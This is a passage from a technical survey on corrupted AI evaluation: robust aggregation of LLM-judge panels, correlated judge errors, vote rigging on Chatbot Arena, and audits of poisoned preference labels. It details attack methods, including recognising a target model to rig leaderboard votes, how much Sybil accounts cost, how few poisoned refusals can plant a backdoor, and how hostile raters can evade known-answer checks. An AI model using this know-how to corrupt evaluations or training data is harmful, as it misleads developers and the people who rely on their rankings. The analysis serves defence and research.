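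The next table covers cases in between, using the beta-binomial model, in which the hostile share varies from panel to panel but averages 20%. A correlation of 0 means one judge's hostility gives no information about the others on the panel, and a correlation of 1 means the judges on a panel are either all hostile or all honest.

| Correlation between judges | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 |
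| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, tripling the panel from five to 15 achieves almost nothing.

### Averages and the geometric median

Many panels of AI judges give scores instead of verdicts, and the evaluator averages them. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, analyse this practice under Huber contamination. Each judge returns a vector of d scores, one for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, and the honest vectors are centred on the true scores. If every judge has the same ε, the bias of the average is

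ε × (mean corrupted scores − true scores)

The number of judges doesn't appear in this formula, so adding judges doesn't reduce the bias, though it does reduce random error. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the bias is unbounded for any panel size, because corrupted scores can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

When scores are on a fixed scale, compromised evaluators can shift the panel's average only by a limited amount. With five attributes scored from 0 to 4, two score vectors are at most 4√5 ≈ 8.9 apart, so if a fraction ε = 10% of evaluators are compromised, the bias in the average is at most 0.89, or 0.4 points per attribute. Rejecting scores outside the scale is enough to guarantee this limit. A bias of 0.4 points could still change which of two similar models looks better.

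Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' vectors. Suppose two honest judges score a response (7, 8) and (8, 7) for accuracy and caution, and a hostile one gives (0, 0). The average is (5, 5), while the geometric median is about (7.2, 7.2). If the hostile judge gave −1,000 for both attributes, the average would fall to about −328 for each, but the geometric median would not change because only the direction of a distant point matters.

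There is no general formula for the geometric median, but the Weiszfeld iteration finds it quickly:

1. Start at the ordinary average.
2. Give each judge a weight equal to 1 divided by the distance between that judge's vector and the current estimate.
3. Compute the weighted average, and repeat until it stops moving.

In the example, both coordinates rise from 5 to 5.98, 6.61 and 6.96 in the first three rounds. The whole computation takes microseconds, while an AI judge takes seconds to read one response.

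A separate median for each attribute would also resist extreme scores, but it works less well when each score is plausible and the combination isn't. If the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, a judge who returns (0, 5) is within the normal range on both attributes but far from the other judges' score vectors.

### Upper and lower bounds

Acharya and colleagues prove that with N independent judges, the error of the geometric median is at most

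(1 − ε − s)/√(1 − 2ε − 2s) × σ(C₁√d + C₂√log(2(1 − ε)/s))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ns²/2). Here σ is the spread of honest scores, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and s is a safety margin that the analyst picks between 0 and ½ − ε. The second factor is a radius around the truth that contains most of the honest vectors. The first is the price of the corrupted ones, and it grows without limit as ε + s approaches one half, which reflects the breakdown point.

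They also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below a constant times

σ(√(d/N) + ε/(1 − ε))

They describe the gap between the two bounds as a factor of √d, about 2.2 for five attributes. The Tukey median would avoid this factor but is much harder to compute. As written, the bounds differ by more than this. The upper bound doesn't shrink as the panel grows, and less corruption lowers it only to about the radius that contains most of the honest vectors. With ε = 10%, five attributes and a very large panel, the upper bound is of order 2.2σ and the lower bound is of order 0.11σ. In a simulation with many judges, the geometric median's error fell to about √d times the lower bound, so the method seems to be more accurate than its theorem guarantees.

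For the three-judge panels that Acharya and colleagues recommend, the upper bound is almost useless. At ε = 10%, s must be below 0.4, so the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of at most 21%. Raising that probability to 95% requires at least 38 judges, or about 150 if the first factor is to stay near 1.

### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

The experiments used 13 openly available models with 4 to 675 billion parameters as judges. The judges scored responses from three benchmarks: HelpSteer 2 (five attributes rated by people), HelpSteer 3 (a single preference score) and UltraFeedback (four attributes scored by GPT-4). Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three judges and replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual score vectors with corrupted ones. The table compares root-mean-square errors.

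| Corrupted scores | Geometric median compared with the average |
| --- | --- |
| All zeros | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score | 1.18 against about 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% corrupted) |
| Random numbers with very large errors | 9.2 against about 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% corrupted) |

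The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because more than 90% of the corrupted numbers lay outside the 0 to 4 scale and a simple range check would have caught nearly every corrupted vector. An estimate with an error of 9.2 is also useless in practice, since the error exceeds the largest possible distance between two valid vectors. The geometric median did badly because it can tolerate only one corrupted judge on a panel of three, and at a 40% corruption rate about 35% of the panels had two or more.

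The third row is better evidence, since all the corrupted scores were valid. Both methods used the same three judges, with 38 billion parameters in total, and the geometric median had about 19% less error. The panel also beat a single 675-billion-parameter judge, which had an error of 1.55. That comparison is less informative, because 30% of the single judge's scores were corrupted too and there were no other judges' scores to offset them.

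Averaging did slightly better when the errors were unbiased, as in a test where Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the reference scores plus random noise. With no added corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting for an evaluator who fears biased scores and can't detect them.

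Some corruption occurred without an adversary, because software may record zeros when it can't extract scores from a judge's reply. This happened in 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, but in 33% for the smallest judge on HelpSteer 3's multilingual prompts. An evaluator can handle these failures without robust statistics by marking the scores as missing and asking the judge again.

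### Judges that fail together

The upper bound assumes that judges fail independently, and they don't. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's scores were close to the reference on each response, and found that these successes and failures had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges. For N judges with correlation γ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

Three judges therefore count as about one and a half. An unlimited number would count as only about two, because the formula can't exceed 1/γ.

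The measured correlation between judges removes the guarantee altogether. For correlated judges, the paper replaces the probability in the upper bound with 1 − 1/(s² × effective number). Since s is below one half, this expression is negative unless the effective number is above four, which no panel with the measured correlation can reach. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is uninformative for panels of three. They suggest that 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 would be enough at s = 0.2, but their formula would require an effective number above 25, and a correlation of 0.2 limits it to five.

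Other measurements also show that panels provide much less information than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

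Unanimous verdicts were also weaker evidence than they seemed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme that treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In a small test described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered six of 46 difficult questions incorrectly.

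Judges that share a base model are an obvious risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.9% for two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. An evaluator relying on public information might count such a pair as two independent judges.

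Choosing judges from different vendors doesn't reliably make their errors less correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 130 models and found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Changing the prompt doesn't reliably help either. In one of the datasets that Hossain and colleagues used, judges with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges with different styles.

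Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models added independent information. Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. An evaluator may have to choose between the most accurate panel and one that is harder to fool with any single method.

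None of these experiments involved hostile judges, so the correlations describe ordinary mistakes. But a response written to fool one model will often fool the others, and a larger panel helps little when the correlation is near 0.5, as the table of hostile majorities shows.

A low correlation between judges does not prove that a panel is safe. Hossain and colleagues simulated an attack on a subgroup of judges by reversing the reference labels on items where judges with a strong bias towards one answer position already favoured the other response. They then kept only the items with the strongest agreement. With 20% of labels reversed, the majority was right on 79% of those items, compared with 90% when the labels were reversed according to simple features such as length. Yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the effective number of independent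 judges from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the verdicts got worse.

Smarter voting rules recovered little of the lost accuracy. In Kohli's study, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and a simulation of independent judges of the same quality. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule, which raised accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point in some tests and lowered it in others. Trusted labels are probably more useful for measuring how often the judges fail together.

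### Hostile evaluators in open networks

Some projects let anyone's computer join a network that runs or grades AI models, so hostile evaluators are a practical concern. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which some agents answer a question and others score each answer on five criteria. A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way at all. The system takes the geometric median of the scores and returns the answer with the highest total.

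In one test, Jo and Park had eight honest evaluators score ten answers to a single question. They added hostile evaluators who gave full marks to a hostile agent's answer and zero to the rest. The system still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but it chose the hostile agent's answer with seven.

The scores moved enough to change the ranking, though this was not a formal breakdown because the seven hostile evaluators were still a minority of the 15. An ordinary median of each answer's total marks would have kept the best honest answer ahead by 66 to 39. The geometric median probably did worse because the seven hostile vectors were identical and all pulled in the same direction, while the honest evaluators disagreed about individual criteria, so their pulls partly cancelled. The geometric median therefore isn't always better than a simpler rule, particularly when hostile evaluators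 can coordinate.

The hostile answer in this test contained obvious advertising, and honest evaluators gave it at most 39 marks out of 100. A subtler answer would have needed fewer hostile votes. Even with three to six hostile evaluators, the answer with advertising ranked above some of the honest answers.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, studied a network that pays computers according to the scores their outputs receive. Five small scoring models graded 2,000 outputs. The average of their scores correlated at 0.58 with a measure of overlap with reference answers, and the median at 0.75. The comparison included no attack, but one scoring model tended to give better outputs lower scores, and the median limited its influence.

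The median did slightly worse than the average when 80% of evaluators were hostile. Lowering scores cut the average payment by 57% under the median and 52% under the average, and raising scores inflated it by 45% and 39%, respectively. Three evaluators scored each output, so with four of the five hostile, every panel had a hostile majority. The median then follows the hostile scores, while any honest evaluator on the panel still influences the average.

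Tian and colleagues also tried adjusting each evaluator's weight according to its past scores, which made almost no difference. Their rule increases an evaluator's weight whenever its score is within five points of the consensus on a ten-point scale. A hostile evaluator could therefore shift every score by three points and still gain weight. The consensus also includes the hostile scores, so a hostile majority would make the honest evaluators look unreliable. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with known answers.

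### Human panels

Human raters seem less likely than AI judges to make the same mistakes. On Kohli's three sets of sentence pairs, ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, while labels from the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5. But the human labels were drawn at random from a pool, which hides any habits that particular people share. Ten raters trained by one vendor could make much more similar mistakes.

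Individual human raters can also be very inaccurate. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists 14 crowdsourced datasets, most with about ten labels per item, in which workers' average error rates ranged from 11% to 51%. In half of them, the average was at least 35%. If 20% of raters on a pass/fail task are hostile and the honest ones err 35% of the time, each vote has a 48% chance of being wrong. Even with independent errors, a majority vote of 15 raters would be wrong about 44% of the time.

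A record of each person's work can make up for hostile workers. In simulations in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018), majority voting got steadily worse as the share of hostile workers rose from zero to 50%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates from patterns of agreement, stayed accurate with nearly half the workers hostile if each worker labelled 100 items. With only two or ten labels per worker, it did little better than chance, although a method that grouped similar workers still performed well.

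The same Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on Kohli's main dataset, at 70.7% against 72.0%. It assumes that judges err independently given the right answer, so it can rate judges as reliable because they make the same errors. Collusion among people would cause the same problem. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of students on an online course who agree to inflate each other's grades.

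## Leaderboards built from public votes

An evaluator can't choose who votes on a public leaderboard, as they could with a panel. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, choose between two models' responses and learn the models' names only after voting. A high rank can bring a developer publicity, funding and customers, so some developers have a reason to cheat.

### From votes to ranks

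Arena fits a Bradley–Terry score for every model to all the votes at once, then sorts the models by score. If one model leads another by g points on the published scale, it should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

of the votes between them. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, while a lead of 4 points means winning 50.6% of the time.

Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, A and B, and A has won 5,058 of 10,000 votes. A leads by about 4 points on the Elo scale. An attacker can put B ahead by adding 117 votes for it or by reversing 59 recorded votes.

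*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes and that the site has about 300 models. If every model appears equally often, each has taken part in about 33,000 battles. Against opponents of similar strength, one extra win raises a model's score by about 347/n points, where n is its number of battles and 347 is 800/ln 10. With 33,000 battles, each extra win adds about 0.01 points, so roughly 380 false votes, or 0.008% of the total, can close a 4-point gap.

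The number of false votes needed to reverse a fixed gap between two models grows in proportion to the total number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they varied the size of their dataset. But more votes also let the site distinguish models that are closer together. With 33,000 battles per model, the smallest statistically significant gap is about 5.3 points, which about 500 false votes can reverse. With four times as many battles, the smallest significant gap is about 2.6 points, which about 1,000 false votes can reverse.

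The attacker can't choose which models appear. About 1.3% of random battles include A or B, so the attacker has to view about 29,000 battles to cast 380 useful votes. If visitors had to vote in every battle they saw, an attacker with 1% of all votes could shift the gap between A and B by only about 7 points, however large the site was. If visitors can skip battles, the attacker could cast that entire 1% in battles that include A or B.

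New models' scores are the easiest to manipulate. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. For a model with 1,000 battles, 29 false wins add about 10 points to its score. The site may also show new models more often, which makes their scores accurate sooner but helps an attacker find them.

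### Two simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

In January 2025, two groups published simulations of vote manipulation that did not alter the live rankings. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers and used 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker recognised the target model's responses 95% of the time and voted only when the target seemed to be present. Simple classifiers had reached that accuracy for most of the models they tested. Anonymity is also weak on leaderboards for image generators, as *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) describes.

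| Change in rank | Votes cast | Battles viewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker viewed dozens of battles for each vote, which gives the site something to detect.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had the attacker vote in every battle. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models can change the target's rank, for instance by lowering a rival's score. Using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, they report that hundreds of new votes can improve a ranking. Their count includes battles without the target, so it is comparable to the last column of the table, not the middle one.

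The detailed results start at 5,000 votes. An attacker who knew every model's identity raised one model from 92nd place to 87th with 5,000 votes, and to 82nd with 20,000. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it one place with 5,000 votes and five places with 20,000. When half the identities were hidden, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from ten places to between four and six.

Keeping past votes secret would give only modest protection. In the main simulation, an attacker who knew only the published scores did about as well as one who could also see past votes. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker without access to past votes gained three places instead of five.

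Fleisig and colleagues later ran similar simulations on about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, and some models rose as many as 20 places with 10%. Models just below a cluster of slightly better ones were the easiest to move, because a small rise in score put them ahead of several others.

### How few votes decide the top rank

Even without an attacker, which model ranks first can depend on a handful of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leading model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the search to added and reversed votes. The table shows how many changes each study needed to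 replace the leader.

| Dataset | Votes | Removals, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Nine added votes were also enough on the Chatbot Arena data. MT-Bench was much more stable, probably because it had expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, so its leader was less likely to have a close rival.

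The two votes that decided the top of Chatbot Arena were both upsets: a leading version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence on the fit, just as flipped labels have the most influence on a reward model. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a clear favourite. Even when they discarded every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the attacker still gained six or seven places. This filter would also remove many honest votes, since a 70% favourite should lose 30% of the time.

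Both searches estimate each vote's influence, change the most influential votes and then refit the scores. The refit confirms that the order changes, but a smaller set of votes might also change it, so a search like this can prove that a ranking is fragile but not that it is robust. On WebDev Arena, one search needed 179 removals and the other 18, although differences in how they treated ties may explain part of the gap.

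A change in rank caused by two votes is less alarming if the site treats the models as tied. Arena now publishes a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions consistent with the models' confidence intervals, which account only for chance. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing two neighbours and separating their confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing their order alone. But on the Chatbot Arena data, doing this to the models in 22nd and 23rd place took only 12 reversed votes, compared with one to change their order.

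### What an extra identity costs

On a public site, the corrupted fraction ε depends on how many identities an attacker can afford. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

(accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of learning to recognise the target

An action is either casting a vote or viewing a battle. They estimated the last term at no more than $440. Without defences, the other two terms are close to zero.

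Suppose an attacker has $10,000, each account can take part in up to 20 battles, and the site has 300 models and 5 million honest votes. The attacker votes in every battle and recognises every model.

| Price of an account | Battles the attacker can afford | Hostile share of all votes | Gap between two models that the attacker can close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | 2,000,000 | 29% | About 200 points |
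| $1 | 200,000 | 3.8% | About 27 points |
| $5 | 40,000 | 0.8% | About 6 points |
| $50 | 4,000 | 0.08% | About 0.6 points |

The honest voters are the same in every row. A site can therefore lower ε by making accounts more expensive for attackers, for example by requiring a phone number, which most honest visitors already have. It can also limit the number of votes per account. Users in the dataset of Huang, Nasr and colleagues cast 3.5 votes each on average, so a limit of 20 would probably affect few honest visitors. However, requiring a login may change how people vote, because they are no longer anonymous.

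A site can also defend its leaderboard by making each action more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that if the site rejected repeated prompts, an attacker would have to spend about $2.20 per prompt to keep recognising the target model. The 45,000 battles needed to move from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. But a developer promoting its own model could avoid most of this cost, because it has easier ways to recognise the model's responses.

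Detecting hostile accounts by their votes is harder. An attacker can look like an ordinary user by voting according to the published ranking whenever the target model isn't in the comparison. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that publishing slightly altered scores would expose attackers who copied them, but the noise needed to do this reliably also distorted the ranking. They conclude that defences can substantially raise the cost of an attack but can't stop a rich attacker, who could hire real people to vote.

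The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users when their study appeared, and its developers were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. At the time, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Arena has since changed what it counts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings began in May 2026 to include votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into battles. The extra votes reduce the effect of a given number of false ones. Arena had to correct these votes for biases towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the one used in the earlier conversation. In June 2026 it added a leaderboard for agents that uses signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes. Faking a whole working session probably takes more effort than casting a vote, but cheap accounts would still make it easier.

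### A certified margin for each pair of models

A leaderboard could publish a rank-reversal margin for each pair of models, meaning the smallest number of false votes that would reverse their order. With two models, counting gives the exact margin, such as the 117 added votes or 59 reversed votes in the first example. When hundreds of models are scored jointly, the searches above give only upper limits on the margin, but a certificate needs a lower limit.

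A simpler score can give a lower limit on how many votes an attacker must reverse to change a ranking. Suppose a site scores each of 300 models by its average win rate against the other 299, with 100 votes for every pair. Reversing one vote changes a model's average by 1/29,900 and the gap between two models by at most twice that. If A leads B by one percentage point, no set of fewer than 150 reversals can put B ahead. This holds whatever the honest voters prefer and whichever votes the attacker picks. Collecting enough votes for all 44,850 pairs is difficult, especially when new models arrive every week.

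The site could also state the margin as a number of accounts. In the 5-million-vote example, closing a 4-point gap took about 380 added votes. If each account can cast 20 votes but view unlimited battles, the attacker needs 19 accounts. If each account can view only 20 battles, the attacker needs about 1,440. At $5 per account, limiting views instead of votes raises the attacker's cost from $95 to about $7,200. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting.

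A safety margin measured by the number of false votes doesn't cover manipulation through honest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that undisclosed private testing had distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, an attacker could raise a target model by up to 15 places by submitting many prompts it handled well and voting sincerely. Entering extra copies of other models could also raise the target by up to 15 places, because a model's score depends partly on which models it is compared with. Together, the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

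A site can reduce the first problem by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. For the second, Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the score that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this version, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

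## Where a bound on the corrupted fraction can come from

The operators of a public leaderboard can use the price of an account to estimate how many false votes an attacker could afford. Developers who buy labels or run graders also need an outside estimate of the corrupted fraction ε, because nearly all the guarantees take ε as given and the labels alone aren't enough to determine it. They can recheck a sample of the labels, hide items with known answers among the work, or limit how much any one person or company supplies.

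### Rechecking labels that have a right answer

Some labels are objectively right or wrong, such as those recording whether a response recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. Suppose a trusted auditor rechecks 1,000 random labels from a large file and finds no errors. If a share ε of the labels were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)^1000, which is below 5% when ε is above 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.3%. One error would raise the limit to 0.47%.

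This works against every kind of label corruption considered so far, including an editor who rewrote labels after seeing the whole file, but it has three conditions:

- Nobody who can change the labels can predict which ones the auditor will check. The developer should fix the file first and draw the sample afterwards.
- The auditor is honest and competent. One who overlooks a tenth of false labels raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.33%, but one who works for the attacker makes the audit worthless.
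- The labels are as reliable on the audited items as on the rest. A random draw from the finished file ensures this, but checking only a vendor's first delivery does not.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits because annotators' labels can change over time. But even an audit that samples from all of six equal weekly deliveries bounds only the average fraction of false labels across them. If that fraction, ε, is 0.3%, all the false labels could be in one week's delivery, where they would make up 1.8% of the labels.

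An audit that finds no false labels can also miss a backdoor. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 labels from a file of 10,000 and finds no errors, that result is compatible with up to 28 false labels in the file. One attack by Sanderson and colleagues used only about 22 poisoned refusals, together with 1% of the preference pairs. To rule out 20 or more false labels, the auditor has to recheck about 14% of the file, whatever its size, which is 1,400 labels out of 10,000 or 140,000 out of a million.

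### Rechecking preferences

Audits are much less precise for preferences, because the auditor will often disagree with an honest rater. Suppose this happens on 25% of pairs. If someone flips a label, the auditor will disagree with it 75% of the time, so the expected rate of disagreement is

0.25(1 − ε) + 0.75ε = 0.25 + 0.5ε

With 1,000 rechecks, chance alone moves the auditor's disagreement rate by about 1.4 percentage points, which shifts the estimate of the corrupted fraction ε by about 2.7 points. Even if the auditor disagrees with exactly 250 labels, as expected for a clean file, ε could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence.

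Rechecking preferences can limit the corrupted fraction ε to a given value, but it takes about 2/ε² rechecks, or about 225,000 for a limit of 0.3%. With 1,000 features, the uniform-coverage bound of Mandal and colleagues was informative only for ε below 0.014%. Showing that ε is that low would take about 100 million rechecks of preferences, or about 21,000 rechecks of objective labels if none of them found corruption.

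These figures assume that the developer knows the honest disagreement rate exactly. If the rate is 27%, a clean file will look 4% corrupted, and if it is 23%, a file with 4% corruption will look clean. The developer could estimate the rate by having two trusted auditors label the same 1,000 pairs. Sampling error in that estimate would raise the limit on ε from 4.6% to about 6.5%. The auditors might also disagree with each other less often than they disagree with honest raters.

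The rate of honest disagreement also depends heavily on the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harm scores that the same people gave to two prompts making the same request in different words. For a pair about the bank Goldman Sachs, 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one person scored the two prompts 100 and 0. A developer who measured the rate on one subject and assumed it held for another could misjudge ε badly.

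Auditors have a better chance of noticing an attack that concentrates on one subject. Suppose an adversary flips 500 labels out of 10,000, all among the 1,000 pairs about drug interactions. The auditor's overall disagreement rate rises only from 25% to 27.5%, which could easily be chance. But a sample of 1,000 would include about 100 drug pairs, and the auditor would disagree with about 50 of those labels instead of 25. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so a developer who breaks the results down by subject would probably find the attack.

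### Hidden items with known answers

Developers can also test raters by mixing items with known answers into their work. Suppose each rater gets 20 such items, and the developer discards all the work of anyone who mislabels one. A rater who falsifies half of their labels has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but one who falsifies 5% has a 36% chance.

A hostile rater does the most damage by falsifying about one label in 21. Some raters who do this will fail the test and have their labels removed, so on average the false labels that stay in the data equal 1.8% of the labels each of them submitted. If 10% of raters are hostile and all follow this strategy, about 0.2% of the remaining labels are false, compared with up to 10% without the test.

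This calculation assumes that hostile raters can't recognise the test items and that honest raters always get them right. If honest raters make one mistake in 100, about 18% of them will fail, so a developer would need a more lenient rule. The test items must also cover the same subjects as the real work. Otherwise, a rater could lie only about a subject missing from the test, such as warfarin, and pass every time. In preference comparisons, only clear-cut pairs have known answers, so a hostile rater can answer those honestly and lie about the close ones.

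Labelling platforms already use known-answer items and trust scores for workers, but *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that malicious examples with correct labels pass these checks.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example this adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Repeats can identify people who answer at random, but not a saboteur who always picks the worse response, because the saboteur's answers are consistent.

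### False labels in commercial data

Public reporting shows that commercial feedback contains false labels but does not give a value for ε. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) found that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. Some projects had more than 10,000 contractors, and one contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for the supplier Mercor, which said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

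The number of dismissals is at best a lower limit on how many contractors used AI. Reviewers had internal instructions not to use AI detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they had to look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, which a careful cheat can avoid.

Most of this was probably carelessness or an attempt to save time, but one contractor described sabotage. This person, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or purposely picked the worst one.

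Random labels from careless raters do less harm than sabotage. Suppose honest raters' preferences correspond to a reward gap of 1 in favour of the better response. If a tenth of all labels are random, the fitted gap falls to 0.89. If a tenth always favour the worse response, it falls to 0.65, and an attacker who concentrates these labels on one subject can reverse the gap there. An audit of preferences can't easily distinguish random labels from sabotage, because 10% random labels raise the disagreement rate by the same 2.5 points as 5% flipped ones. Counting careless labels as corrupted is therefore the safe choice, though it increases ε and weakens the guarantee.

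Contractors who use AI can do more harm than those who click at random, because people who use the same chatbot repeat its mistakes. If a fifth of contractors used the same chatbot, it would in effect supply a fifth of the labels, even though the contractors meant no harm.

False labels can also make up a large part of a single project's data. Futurism, citing documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained, reported that contractors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a Scale AI spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said that safeguards removed spam before delivery to customers. If so, ε was much lower in the delivered data than in the submitted data, but a customer would need its own audit to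 confirm this.

Ghafouri and colleagues provide evidence on honest but unstable ratings. Their appendix suggests that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed fewer of the majority's harm labels than the 18.6% they report. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, either from all raters or from only the more or less consistent half. The majority label differed from the all-rater result on 17 prompts when they used the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used the less consistent half.

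Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) report in *PluriHarms* that the dataset has 150 prompts. If the analysis used all of them, keeping only the consistent raters changed 11.3% of the labels. The two counts together come to 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts likely to cause disagreement, so filtering would probably change fewer labels on ordinary prompts.

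None of these results measures an attack. Inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad raters, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half reduces noise but also makes the standard of harm stricter. Because inconsistency is measured by how much a person's scores vary within a theme, someone who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones could also look inconsistent.

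### When one supplier is compromised

An audit of a supplier's past work gives little evidence about its future work if an attacker takes it over next month. Suppose 1,000 raters do equal amounts of work and each independently has a 1% chance of being hostile. There is a 99.8% chance that the hostile share, ε, is at most 2%. But if they all work through one vendor that has a 1% chance of being compromised, ε is zero 99% of the time and could be 100% otherwise. The expected share is 1% in both cases, but only the independent raters give a useful bound.

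Large suppliers are common in this industry. More than 900,000 freelancers work on Scale AI's Outlier platform, whose clients include Meta and Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that about 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. One compromised supplier could therefore affect several developers at once.

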